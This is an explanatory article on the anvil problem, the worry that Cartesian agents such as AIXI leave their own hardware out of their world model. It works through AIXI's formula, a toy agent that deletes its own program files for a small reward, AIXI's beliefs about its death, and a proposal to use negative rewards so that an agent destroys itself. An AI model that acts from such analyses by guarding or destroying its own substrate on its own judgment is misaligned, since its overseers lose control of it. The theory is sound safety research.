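# The anvil problem: agents that leave their own hardware out of their picture of the world

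## What are a Cartesian agent and the anvil problem?

The anvil problem is an objection to a standard way of modelling intelligent agents, which places the agent's computation outside the world it acts on. Such an agent may learn a great deal about its surroundings, but its picture of the world leaves out the machine it runs on. The worry is that it might therefore destroy or change that machine without foreseeing the consequences. Researchers call these agents Cartesian, or dualistic, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, and most of the debate about the anvil problem has been about AIXI.

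An agent's substrate, or "the machine" it runs on, is everything its computation depends on, including its processor, memory, code, servers and, if it is a neural network, the learned numbers called weights.

### The agent-environment loop

In the agent-environment loop, the agent sends an action, the environment sends back a percept, and the cycle repeats. A percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. When someone plays a video game they have never seen before, for example, pressing a button is an action, the picture on the screen is the observation, and the change in the score is the reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. He adds that rewards can be very scarce, as in chess, where a player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at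 every other moment.

The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is the rule that turns the history into the next action. Because the policy takes in the whole history, an agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its policy stays the same. For example, the policy "Press whichever button has given the most reward so far" will lead to different buttons on different days. The trouble with Cartesian agents depends on this distinction between behaviour and policy.

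Our player also has to work out which game he is playing. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the player Alexei and treat his game as a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. Alexei can hold in his head every game he could be playing, and he rules out the ones that do not fit what he sees. The games he starts with are his hypothesis class, the set of possible environments to which an agent assigns nonzero probability.

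### AIXI in words

AIXI is an extreme version of Alexei. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment, meaning every world whose percepts some computer program could produce when given the agent's actions. Each program is one guess about the world. Every extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, which is a precise version of Ockham's preference for simple explanations. AIXI drops any program that a new percept contradicts. To choose an action, it averages, by weight, the rewards that the remaining programs predict from now until the end of its lifetime, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Hutter writes all of this as a one-line formula.

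For example, suppose that only two programs are left, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. Both predict that a red button gives 1 point per press. For a blue button, the shorter program predicts 0 points per press and the longer one predicts 3. If one move remains, red is worth 1 point and blue only 0.6 (a 20% chance of 3), so AIXI presses red. If ten moves remain, pressing red every time gives 10 points. Pressing blue first shows which program is right, and gives a 20% chance of 30 points (ten blue presses) and an 80% chance of 9 (one blue press, then nine red ones). The average is 13.2 points, so AIXI presses blue.

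AIXI explores without a built-in curiosity drive. It experiments whenever it expects the knowledge to bring more later reward than the experiment loses, and it stops once it is sure enough about its world.

Nobody could build AIXI, because it is incomputable, meaning that no program could carry out its calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The report describes AIXI as optimal because no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's own weights, though other agents can collect more reward in particular environments. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which limits program length and computing time, but it was still far too slow to run. A looser approximation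 learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### The boundary, and agents without one

The loop can be drawn as two boxes, one for the agent and one for the environment, with an arrow in each direction. The Cartesian boundary is the line between the boxes. *The Problem with AIXI*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes it as a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can pass through. Heat, hammers and software updates cannot cross it.

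So nothing in the environment can change the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept this description of AIXI, which Hutter created. They call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in the sense that its policy is fixed. Its actions adapt to what it perceives, but no event in the environment overwrites the policy. They also compare it to a person playing a video game, who does not think the game is simulating them.

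The assumption is nearly true for a person playing a video game, since nothing that happens on the screen will rewire the player's brain. It fails for any agent whose physical processor is inside the world it acts on. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot, like Honda's ASIMO, with an AIXI brain. The brain receives camera images and sound, and sends commands to the limbs and a loudspeaker. In the mathematics, the brain has no other contact with the world, but physically it sits in a metal head that the robot's own arms can reach.

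An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can change it. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of everything else. The last property matters most for the anvil problem, because if Emmy's thinking runs on ordinary matter, it is open to anything that can happen to ordinary matter.

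Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, have a handy vocabulary for the contrast. A Cartesian agent holds beliefs about environments, which may contain other agents but never the agent itself. An embedded agent holds beliefs about universes, each of which contains the agent along with its surroundings, and so it has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. (The word "embedded" also has a weaker use. When Hutter wrote in 2012 of an agent "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment", he meant AIXI, and he meant only that it interacts with one.)

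Other theories of agency share this separation with AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues attribute it to the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, and Demski and Garrabrant find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency. AIXI stands out because Hutter specified it completely, so people who disagree about what it would do can check the definition.

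### Where the anvil comes from

*Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry by Fox, traces the image to a blog comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He posted it on 15 March 2008 under an essay called "Qualitatively Confused" on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong later grew. Another commenter had claimed that, given enough computing time, one could build a working AI out of AIXItl. Yudkowsky disagreed and gave three reasons. The first was that AIXI and AIXItl would each, sooner or later, drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens". His reason was that neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. He added in parentheses that the agent would be testing some hypothesis on which dropping the anvil ought to bring reward.

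Dropping the anvil is like pressing the blue button in the example above. Trying the blue button looked worthwhile because, under both programs, the agent could still press the red button nine times if the result was disappointing. But a robot that has crushed its own processor can't take any further actions.

In a 2012 book chapter, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox described a milder form of the problem, in which AIXI would not care if an anvil were about to drop on its head. Here AIXI only has to be indifferent to the anvil, whereas in the stronger form it drops the anvil on itself because the experiment looks worth doing. Both problems arise because the agent's picture of the world leaves out its own hardware.

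Yudkowsky makes two claims in this sentence. The first is that AIXI cannot conceive of damage to its own computation, and the second is that it will at some point destroy itself. The second does not follow from the first alone, because an agent could lack the concept of its own destruction and still avoid anvils for some other reason. The sentence comes from a comment in a blog thread, where readers wouldn't expect a proof of the second claim.

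### Destroying, altering and improving the substrate

The anvil example illustrates only one of the things an agent can do to its own hardware, which is to destroy it. The computation then stops, and the agent takes no more actions and receives no more percepts.

The loop can continue after damage or alteration. If a memory chip overheats and some of its bits flip, or the contents of a code file change, the agent goes on choosing actions, but by a different rule from the one it used to make its plans. Orseau and Ring (2012) examine a case of this sort in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. Theoretical models such as AIXI typically give the agent unlimited resources and a perfect memory of its whole history. Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can modify it.

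An agent might also improve its substrate, with a faster processor or better code. Fox expects any general AI to try to enhance its own intelligence by rewriting its implementation or building a successor, perhaps without regard for whether the current version survives. The Cartesian agent's likely mistake here is to miss the opportunity. Hutter was more hopeful in 2012, and answered "likely yes" when he considered whether AIXI would improve itself, since improvement brings more reward. That seems right for a better camera or a stronger arm, whose benefits show up in the percepts, but it is much less clear for the part that chooses actions. AIXI's plans already assume that it will find the best action at every future step, so they would show no gain from improving that part.

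### Ignorance and structural error

Two quite different failures could lie behind a dropped anvil, and people who argue about AIXI often run them together.

Ignorance means that the agent lacks a fact it could learn, like a child who has not yet found out that hot stoves burn. Hutter's robot starts with essentially no knowledge of our world, so he remarks that without a teacher it would run out of battery. But nothing in its design prevents it from learning. Hutter suggests making its reward depend partly on its battery level. When the robot lets the charge fall, the reward falls too, and the programs that link the two gain weight relative to the others.

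An agent's error is structural when its model has no place for the relevant fact. For a Cartesian agent, that fact is roughly that its rule for choosing actions runs on a particular chip and changes if the chip changes. Every hypothesis in AIXI's class predicts percepts given actions. The hypotheses differ over what the actions lead to, but none covers where the actions come from, because the loop is set up so that the policy supplies them. Evidence cannot correct this error, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by a factor that reflects how well that hypothesis predicted the latest percept. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and one outside the class never enters the calculation.

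Genewein and colleagues describe a further difficulty with AIXI. AIXI is incomputable and its hypotheses are all computable, so no hypothesis contains a working AIXI, and the agent cannot regard itself as embedded in any world it considers. An agent that ran on a real computer would not face this particular obstacle, but it could still be Cartesian if its designers built it to treat its own policy as something outside the world.

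The critics argue that learning more ordinary facts about its hardware would not solve the agent's problem. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, a Cartesian agent with detailed and accurate models of its hardware would still fail to recognise dramatic damage to that hardware for what it was. The robot might know the weight, current draw and melting point of the box in its head, but only in the way it knows facts about the refrigerator.

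An agent is ignorant of a fact if some sequence of percepts would raise the probability it gives to that fact, and experience or a good teacher may then correct it. If no sequence would, the error is structural and the agent needs a different model. An intermediate case arises because AIXI's class contains programs in which the screen goes black after the anvil falls and every later reward is zero. An agent that came to favour such a program would avoid anvils without representing the fact that its computation can stop. In 2012, Hutter listed among the open questions about AIXI whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs parts of it built in. If the error is structural, learning could at most lead the agent to a program of this kind, and the dispute is over whether that would be an adequate substitute.

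## What does AIXI get wrong about the machine it runs on?

AIXI's mistake about its own hardware is easiest to see in its formula, which treats every future action as a free and perfect choice.

### The formula

Suppose that the agent is at step $t$ of a lifetime that ends at step $m$. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter, $a$ stands for an action and $e$ for a percept, which includes a reward $r$. AIXI takes the action

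$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \; \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; (r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_{1:m}) \,=\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The subscript $1{:}m$ means "from step 1 to step $m$".

It helps to start from the right. Take one complete story of the agent's life, which lists every action and every percept from the first step to the last. The final sum collects all the programs that would produce exactly those percepts when given those actions. A program of 10 bits adds $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024, and one of 12 bits adds 1/4096. Since the story starts at step 1, a program that contradicts anything AIXI has already perceived adds nothing. The bracket to the left adds up the rewards in the story from now on, so the product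 is a reward total weighted by how plausible the story is. (To get a true average, one would divide by the combined weight of all the programs that fit the past. That number is the same for every action, so it makes no difference to the choice.)

The rest of the formula alternates between maxima and sums. Each sum runs over the percepts the environment might send at that step, and each maximum picks the action with the best total. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call this pattern expectimax and describe it as an adaptation of minimax. In minimax, a chess program assumes that both it and its opponent will make their best moves, whereas AIXI faces chance instead of an opponent.

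The maximum for step $t+1$ comes after the sum over the percepts of step $t$, so AIXI can see what happens before it chooses again. In the example of the red and blue buttons, an agent that had to fix all ten presses in advance could expect at most 10 points, by pressing red every time. AIXI's plan to try blue once and then decide was worth 13.2. The extra 3.2 points come entirely from the later maxima, so they depend on AIXI still being there after the first press, able to look at the result and choose well.

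### What the later maxima take for granted

Only the first maximum is a choice AIXI makes now; the others are forecasts of its later choices, made without any evidence about its hardware. The formula contains the same maxima whether or not the predicted future includes an anvil landing on the processor. Yampolskiy and Fox made this point in their 2012 chapter, crediting Daniel Dewey. They wrote that AIXI, by definition, keeps choosing the maximising action even after the predictable destruction of the hardware computing it.

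Suppose the blue button also jams the agent's controller, so that the agent keeps pressing blue whatever it sees. Pressing blue first is now worth 6 points (a 20% chance of 30), which is less than the 10 points for red. With the same two programs, the formula still gives blue a value of 13.2, so the agent presses blue.

A realistic forecast would replace each later maximum in AIXI's calculation with an estimate of what the machine will actually do. Leike and Hutter define the value of any policy, however bad, as the expected reward from following it, and the optimal value as the highest that any policy can reach. An engineer could use the first definition to work out how much reward a jammed controller will get. AIXI never does this because it plans with the optimal value at every step.

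AIXI's hypotheses can't fill the gap directly, because they predict percepts from actions and assign no probability to the actions themselves. None of them could contain the claim "After the anvil falls, I will probably press buttons at random."

AIXI's memory is also protected by definition. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two computers that share one tape for actions and another for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot access, so nothing in the environment can erase the agent's memory. Imagine a robot that reads a four-digit door code on a wall. It can reach the door by a long corridor, or by a short one with a magnet that will erase its memory. AIXI's formula sums over the codes the robot might read and then, for each code, takes the maximum over what the robot could enter at the keypad. The calculation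 therefore has the robot entering the right digits whichever corridor it takes. The robot takes the short corridor and expects to get in, but it arrives with no memory of the code and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

The maxima also hide the benefit of upgrades. Suppose that a machine plans with AIXI's formula, but its slow processor finds the best button, worth 1 point, only 60% of the time. Otherwise it presses a button worth nothing. An upgrade would use up one step and raise the success rate to 90%. Over ten steps, the machine would earn 6 points on average without the upgrade and 8.1 with it. But it predicts that it will find the best button every time, so it expects 10 points without the upgrade and 9 with it, and turns the upgrade down.

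AIXI itself would be right to turn down the upgrade. In a LessWrong post called *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Cole Wyeth remarks that an optimal intelligence does not need to improve itself, and grants that AIXI is not a model of self-improving AI. A being that computed the formula exactly, from outside the world, would make correct predictions about its later choices, its memory and its upgrades. The same predictions are false for a machine inside the world that plans by the formula or something close to it.

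### Deleting the wrong files

The error can lead an agent to destroy itself even when the reward at stake is small. Suppose an agent runs as a process on a server and has ten steps left. It earns 0.5 points for every step it keeps running. Deleting certain files would earn it 0.6 points at once, perhaps because its operators reward it for freeing disk space. These files contain the agent's own program, and deleting them stops its process. The agent has deleted many other files before, and doing so never reduced its later rewards.

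If the agent leaves the files alone, it expects ten steps at 0.5 points each, or 5.0 points. If it deletes them, it expects 0.6 points now and nine more steps at 0.5, or 5.1 points. So it deletes them, the process stops, and the agent ends up with 0.6 points.

The agent may know a lot about the files, including their size, their location and that they hold the code of a particular process. But its forecast for the nine later steps is wrong, because under the formula the agent still chooses well in those steps, when nothing is running. The agent's record is also misleading, because it can contain only deletions that the agent survived, unless someone restores the agent from a backup and shows it what happened.

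The margin is narrow, though. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to programs in which all reward stops after this particular deletion. Deleting is then worth $0.6 + 4.5(1-p)$ points, and the agent leaves the files alone once $p$ is above 1/45, or about 2.2%. As with the anvil, AIXI's class does contain such programs. (It also contains programs that stop sending percepts altogether, which raise questions of their own.)

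These programs are longer than the alternatives because they must treat the files as an exception to a rule that has always held. Suppose there are only two programs, one with the exception and one without. If the exception adds five bits, $p$ is 1/33, or 3%, and the agent keeps its files. If it adds six bits, $p$ is 1/65, or 1.5%, and the agent deletes them. The agent has the same false picture of its later choices in both cases, but it survives only in the first.

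### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis class

An environment can also imitate a broken agent. For example, AIXI's class of environments includes programs in which the world ignores every command after the anvil falls. The formula still maximizes over later actions, but the choice makes no difference because every action leads to the same rewards. A short program can represent damage this simple.

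The robot that lost its memory is much harder to imitate. A program that predicts what happens at the keypad has to work out what AIXI would do with a blank record, and no program can do that in general. Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable for any choice of the universal computer $U$.

Suppose someone has written a program that computes AIXI's policy. We can then build a world that runs a copy of this program and gives the agent a reward of 0 as long as its actions match the copy's. After the first mismatch, the reward is 1 at every step. Because the copy is computable, the world is too, so it belongs to the class of worlds AIXI considers and has some starting weight, say 0.001.

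When AIXI acts in this world, it does what its copy does, so it gets 0 every time. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the average reward it expects per step eventually falls below 0.001. But the spiteful world has predicted every percept correctly, so its probability is still at least 0.001, and in that world any departure from the policy gives a reward of 1 at every later step. AIXI should therefore expect an average reward of at least 0.001 per step from departing, which is more than it expects from following its policy. This contradicts the fact that AIXI always takes the best plan, so the program cannot exist.

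The environments in AIXI's class don't have to be fully computable, as long as a computer can approach their probabilities from below, with estimates that only ever rise. AIXI is harder to compute than these environments. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. One reason is that a computer may never be able to tell whether two actions are exactly tied. An agent that accepts a slightly worse action avoids this problem.

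This matters because agents like AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class. A world that contained a physical AIXI would violate that assumption, which Leike and Hutter regard as weak because the class is so large. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of an AIXI agent whose environment may contain another AIXI agent, which would put the true environment outside the class. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, two physically identical agents of this type could never fully understand each other. Neither could draw direct conclusions about its own computations from its twin's, whereas a person who sees someone else suffer brain damage concludes that it could happen to them.

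AIXItl is computable, but that alone doesn't solve this problem. At each step it compares all programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most time $t$ per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep programs from winning with inflated estimates, Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, requires a proof that a program never overestimates its expected reward.

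According to Hutter, AIXItl takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ time to compute each action. If $t$ is one second and $l$ is 20 bits, each action takes about a million seconds, or 12 days. A candidate limited to one second per step cannot reproduce 12 days of computation, so AIXItl is not among its own candidates. Critics have also objected that AIXItl's program is longer than $l$ bits, but the argument from computing time holds however short the program is.

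AIXItl also makes the same mistake as AIXI about later choices. Each candidate program estimates the reward it would collect if it kept choosing the actions until the end. A proof that this estimate is not too high doesn't account for the possibility that the machine will stop running the candidate or run a damaged copy of it.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. AIXI has no exact model of itself, but Xia points out that mathematicians reason about uncomputable things all the time, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. This seems a good reply as far as it goes. People can't simulate their own brains either, and they avoid anvils with only a rough idea of how a brain works. AIXI's class contains rough models of its hardware too. But even an exact model of the hardware would not replace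 the maxima in AIXI's formula.

### A sensor that reads the agent's memory

Xia also makes a more practical proposal, which is to attach a scanner that sweeps over AIXItl's transistors and reports a 0 or a 1 for the state of each. Xia thinks AIXItl can already include a model of itself in its model of the environment and lacks only the data. Hutter's equations don't limit what kind of information the agent may perceive, so the scanner's output could supply it. AIXItl would learn how its body relates to its surroundings from its ordinary sensors, and how its computations relate to its hardware from the scanner. Xia argues that this would give it a realistic view of its own mind and body.

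Bensinger replies that predicting a sensor differs from predicting one's own choices. Even if AIXI forecast every reading correctly, it would still predict that its future actions will result from updating on its present memories. The equation fixes that prediction, so no reading can change it.

The file-deleting agent shows why he is right. Suppose it has a scanner and has learned exactly what a deletion does to the storage cells. It predicts that the cells holding its own program will read as blank. This prediction is about a percept, so it enters the formula through one of the sums. The next maximum comes after that sum and picks the best action given the whole history, including the blank reading. The nine later steps still count for 0.5 points each, so deleting still comes out at 5.1.

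Suppose the agent always presses red next when a certain transistor in its memory is on. AIXI's programs can't use even this perfect correlation to predict the agent's next press, because they receive the presses as input. When AIXI plans ahead to a moment when the transistor will be on, it still treats blue as an option, just like red.

A scanner could still help indirectly. If blank readings had coincided with lost reward in the past, a program in which reward stops when certain cells go blank might be short enough to push $p$ above the 2.2% that the agent needs. This would require that someone had already interfered with the hardware and that the agent had seen the results. The scanner would then give the agent a useful warning, but not the self-model that Xia promised.

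People can have false beliefs about their own minds and still expect a drug to impair their choices, but AIXI's formula has no place for that expectation. Wyeth observes in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that humans survived for thousands of years as dualists before materialism began to spread, so perhaps it asks too much of AIXI to expect it to be right about its own mind. But even someone who believes in an immortal soul knows better than to take a sleeping pill before a long drive, because they expect the pill to make their later choices worse.

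### From a false picture to a dropped anvil

Wyeth now considers many of the objections to AIXI roughly correct but not formal enough. He calls an earlier version of his post, which claimed to rebut nearly all of them, "a drastic overstatement". But he disputes the inference from Cartesian dualism to self-destruction. He argues that nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this doesn't prove it will destroy itself.

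He also argues that an approximation of AIXI would form many accurate beliefs about its hardware. It might even conclude that the box in its head computes something like AIXI and pursues the same reward it does. It would then have a reason to defend the box as an ally.

This argument works only if the agent's programs make reward depend on the box. AIXI forecasts that the best actions will keep coming whether or not the box survives, so an ally that only repeats those actions adds nothing. But in some programs every command passes through the box, and the arms stop responding once it breaks. An agent that gave those programs enough weight would guard the box as carefully as its arms, without needing to know that the box does its thinking.

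A history in which the box has never failed fits both kinds of program, so their relative weight depends on their lengths. Those lengths depend on the universal computer $U$, and Hutter's definition allows any $U$. Wyeth cites a result by Jan Leike that, for some badly chosen universal computers, AIXI settles into a rigid policy such as always taking the same action. An exception that takes five bits on one computer may take fifty on another, and the file-deleting agent needed it to take no more than five.

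Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head therefore needs further assumptions about the choice of $U$, the agent's experience so far and the reward it expects from the anvil. His other claim, that AIXI cannot conceive of a change to its own computation, follows from the formula alone.

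## Can AIXI expect its own death?

An agent that doesn't know what its processor does could still avoid anvils if it expected its percepts to stop after an anvil fell. Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI cannot expect this. He is unsure what AIXI would expect to see after smashing its hardware. It might expect the same laboratory as before, or a sharper picture because the gritty camera lens is out of the way, but he thinks it would never expect death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) disagree in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they find that AIXI's beliefs, as Hutter defined them, include a probability of death.

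### Missing probability

A program in AIXI's class might print percepts for 50 steps and then enter an endless loop, never printing a 51st. Nobody can remove all such programs from the class in advance, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will get stuck. So AIXI has to give them some weight, and once they stop printing, that weight is no longer assigned to any next percept.

Suppose that AIXI is considering an action after which it could see only a red light or a green one. Its programs give red a 60% chance and green 30%. The other 10% belongs to programs that print nothing. An assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than 1 is a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the loss is

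$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$. Here it is 1 − 0.6 − 0.3, or 10%.

Martin and colleagues read this number as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If no percept arrives, the agent's policy has no input and the agent never acts again. The definition covers any series of death rates, because for each one there is a semimeasure whose losses match it.

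On this definition, AIXI's hypotheses include worlds in which the percepts stop, and AIXI gives those worlds some weight from the start. So Bensinger is wrong that death lies outside AIXI's hypotheses.

### The "DEATH" symbol

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia tries to add death by hand, letting the programs print a 2, called "DEATH", as well as 0s and 1s. Bensinger answers that the label changes nothing, since AIXI could still predict more 0s and 1s after a 2. So Xia also deletes every hypothesis in which a 2 is followed by anything but another 2. Xia then remarks that one might as well allow programs that halt, because they serve the same purpose.

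Martin and colleagues prove a version of this remark. For any environment with semimeasure loss, they build a partner environment with one extra percept, which carries a reward of 0. Wherever the original environment loses some probability, say 10%, the partner assigns it to the new percept. Once the new percept appears, it repeats forever, whatever the agent does. The partner's probabilities add up to 1, and every policy has the same expected reward in both environments. An agent that maximises reward therefore behaves the same way in both.

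Suppose an agent earns 1 point at each step it survives and has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Over three steps it expects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439 points. It expects the same total in the partner environment, because each step it spends dead there earns 0 points.

So AIXI plans as if it would receive a reward of 0 at every step after death, although no one specified that value. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can take death into account without explicitly representing it.

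Their proof counts the rewards an agent collects before it dies. The AIXI formula given earlier counts only programs that print every percept up to the end of the agent's lifetime, so a program that gives 9 points of reward and then gets stuck adds nothing. Leike and Hutter showed that the two ways of calculating value are not equivalent. But in both, as long as rewards can't be negative, an action gets a lower value if more programs get stuck after it.

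Xia has two other suggestions. The first is that AIXI ignores all rewards after a fixed horizon, which Xia thinks is equivalent to being dead. Bensinger points out that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, while an accident can destroy the agent at any time before it. The second is to delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after a percept that signals imminent death. The programmers would then have to list in advance every pattern of pixels that a webcam might show just before a fatal accident.

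### How many bits does death cost?

Bensinger's second argument is that AIXI would give death too little weight even if its hypothesis class included death. For any program that prints everything the agent has perceived so far and then halts, he argues, a shorter one prints the same percepts and carries on, because halting is an extra rule that nothing in the agent's experience requires. The longer program gets less weight, so AIXI will never strongly expect to die.

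Xia replies with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. A good predictor should expect it to continue with 2 and then endless 0s, even though the predictor has never seen a 0 before. Bensinger accepts the example but denies that an agent's life looks like it. By the time AIXI reaches a cliff, its history is a complicated series of ups and downs in which every run of 0s has eventually been followed by a 1. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast one morning. However badly it goes, this person won't conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt.

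Bensinger seems right that AIXI would not strongly expect death, but a weak expectation may be enough to deter it from a fatal action. With ten steps left, the file-deleting agent from the previous section kept its files if it assigned a probability of at least about 2.2% to programs in which the deletion ends all reward, so the exception could take up to five bits. Programs that get stuck count towards this 2.2%, since getting stuck has the same value as receiving 0 reward forever. The threshold falls as the agent's remaining future gets longer. With 1,000 steps left, it is 0.02%, and the exception can take up to 12 bits.

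But an exception can also raise the reward. For every program in which the deletion ends all reward, there may be another of the same length in which it permanently doubles the reward from 0.5 to 1 point per step. If the agent gives these two programs equal weight, the expected gain exactly cancels the expected loss, and the agent deletes its files. So the agent's choice depends on the number of bits needed to specify the rival exceptions as well as the number needed to specify death.

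Bensinger also assumes that a halt needs its own instruction, which isn't always true. Suppose a program simulates a physical world and reads the percepts off a simulated camera. When an anvil crushes that camera, the program has nothing left to read. It may then print black pixels, print noise or get stuck, depending on its rule for reading the camera. If it gets stuck, the percepts end without any special rule about anvils.

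### A shift in the rewards

Missing probability always counts as a reward of 0, so the agent's attitude to death depends on which numbers its designers use for the other rewards. Martin and colleagues first show this for an agent that already knows its true environment and so has nothing to learn about it.

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 0.7 points per step by working. It could also jump off a cliff, which would end its percepts at once. Working is worth 7 points and jumping is worth 0, so the robot works. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, working is worth −3 points and jumping is still worth 0, so the robot jumps.

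In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change which plan is best, because every plan would lose 10 points over the ten steps. Here, a plan that ends early would lose fewer points, so the best plan could change.

The theorems cover actions that bring certain and immediate death, which has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids such an action as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a deadly action whenever one is available. If rewards can be positive or negative, the same reasoning implies that the agent chooses death when its best plan for staying alive has an expected total reward below 0.

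Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own safety risk. Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes the agent knows which actions are deadly. AIXI doesn't start with this knowledge, and each failed suicide attempt would make it less confident that the method works.

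### What survival teaches

AIXI has only an estimate of its chance of dying, which it revises as it goes along. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one is safe and the other has a 10% death rate per step. At the start, AIXI expects a death rate of 5% per step.

Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the risky world by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After 20 steps, this relative weight is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The probability of the risky world is then 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, and the expected death rate is a tenth of that, about 1.1%. After 50 steps, the expected death rate is 0.05%. If AIXI has been in the risky world all along, its real chance of dying at the next step is still 10%.

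Martin and colleagues attribute this to a selection effect. AIXI only has experiences in which it survives, and these are evidence for the safe world. Its death would be evidence for the risky world, but AIXI can't learn from it.

The reasoning itself isn't faulty. If 1,000 agents start in the safe world and 1,000 in the risky one, then after 20 steps all the agents in the safe world are still alive, along with about 122 in the risky world. Each survivor thinks it has an 11% chance of being in the risky world, and about 11% of the survivors are. But the 122 agents in the risky world badly underestimate their danger, and they grow more confident that they are safe with every step they survive.

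Any risky world that a computer can simulate has a safe twin, which keeps the relative chances of the percepts but removes the risk of death. AIXI's class includes this twin, and each risk that AIXI survives shifts weight towards it. Martin and colleagues prove that the death rate AIXI expects along its actual history goes to 0, whatever the true rate. A bias against the safe twin would only delay this. If the twin's program were seven bits longer, the risky world would start out 128 times as likely, but with a 10% chance of death per step, the twin would be ahead after 47 survived steps.

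AIXI also comes to expect a death rate of 0 in a world that really is safe. So if it lives long enough, its estimate along its own path approaches 0 whether the world is safe or dangerous, and it can't infer from that estimate how dangerous its life has been.

Even so, AIXI doesn't necessarily come to think it is immortal. In another example from the same paper, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI never jumps. Only surviving a risk makes it think death less likely, and the safe action carries no risk in either the dangerous world or its twin. Repeating that action therefore gives AIXI no evidence for one world over the other, so it goes on believing that a jump might kill it.

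In the discussion under *The Problem with AIXI*, one commenter argues that AIXI would not learn about death even by watching an identical twin being destroyed, because the destruction is just another percept and AIXI's own percepts continue. This may be too strong. A program with one rule for every machine of that kind could be shorter than a program that makes an exception for one machine, so the sight might still shift AIXI's expectations. But AIXI would need a program that links the destroyed machine to AIXI's own percepts, and the machines' similar appearance does not provide that link.

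### Death, ignorance or rounding error?

One way to remove the missing probability is Solomonoff normalisation, which scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. It is named after Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI uses. In the example of the lights, 60% and 30% become 67% and 33%, and the 10% chance of seeing nothing disappears.

Normalising AIXI's overall beliefs can make it reckless. Suppose AIXI gives 99% probability to a program that stops producing output if AIXI jumps off a cliff, and 1% to a program in which AIXI would find 2 points at the bottom. Staying put is worth 1 point. Without normalisation, the jump is worth 0.02 points, so AIXI stays. With normalisation, the first program drops out of the calculation because it predicts nothing after the jump. The jump is then worth 2 points, so AIXI jumps. Bensinger's claim that AIXI cannot expect death is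 true of the normalised version.

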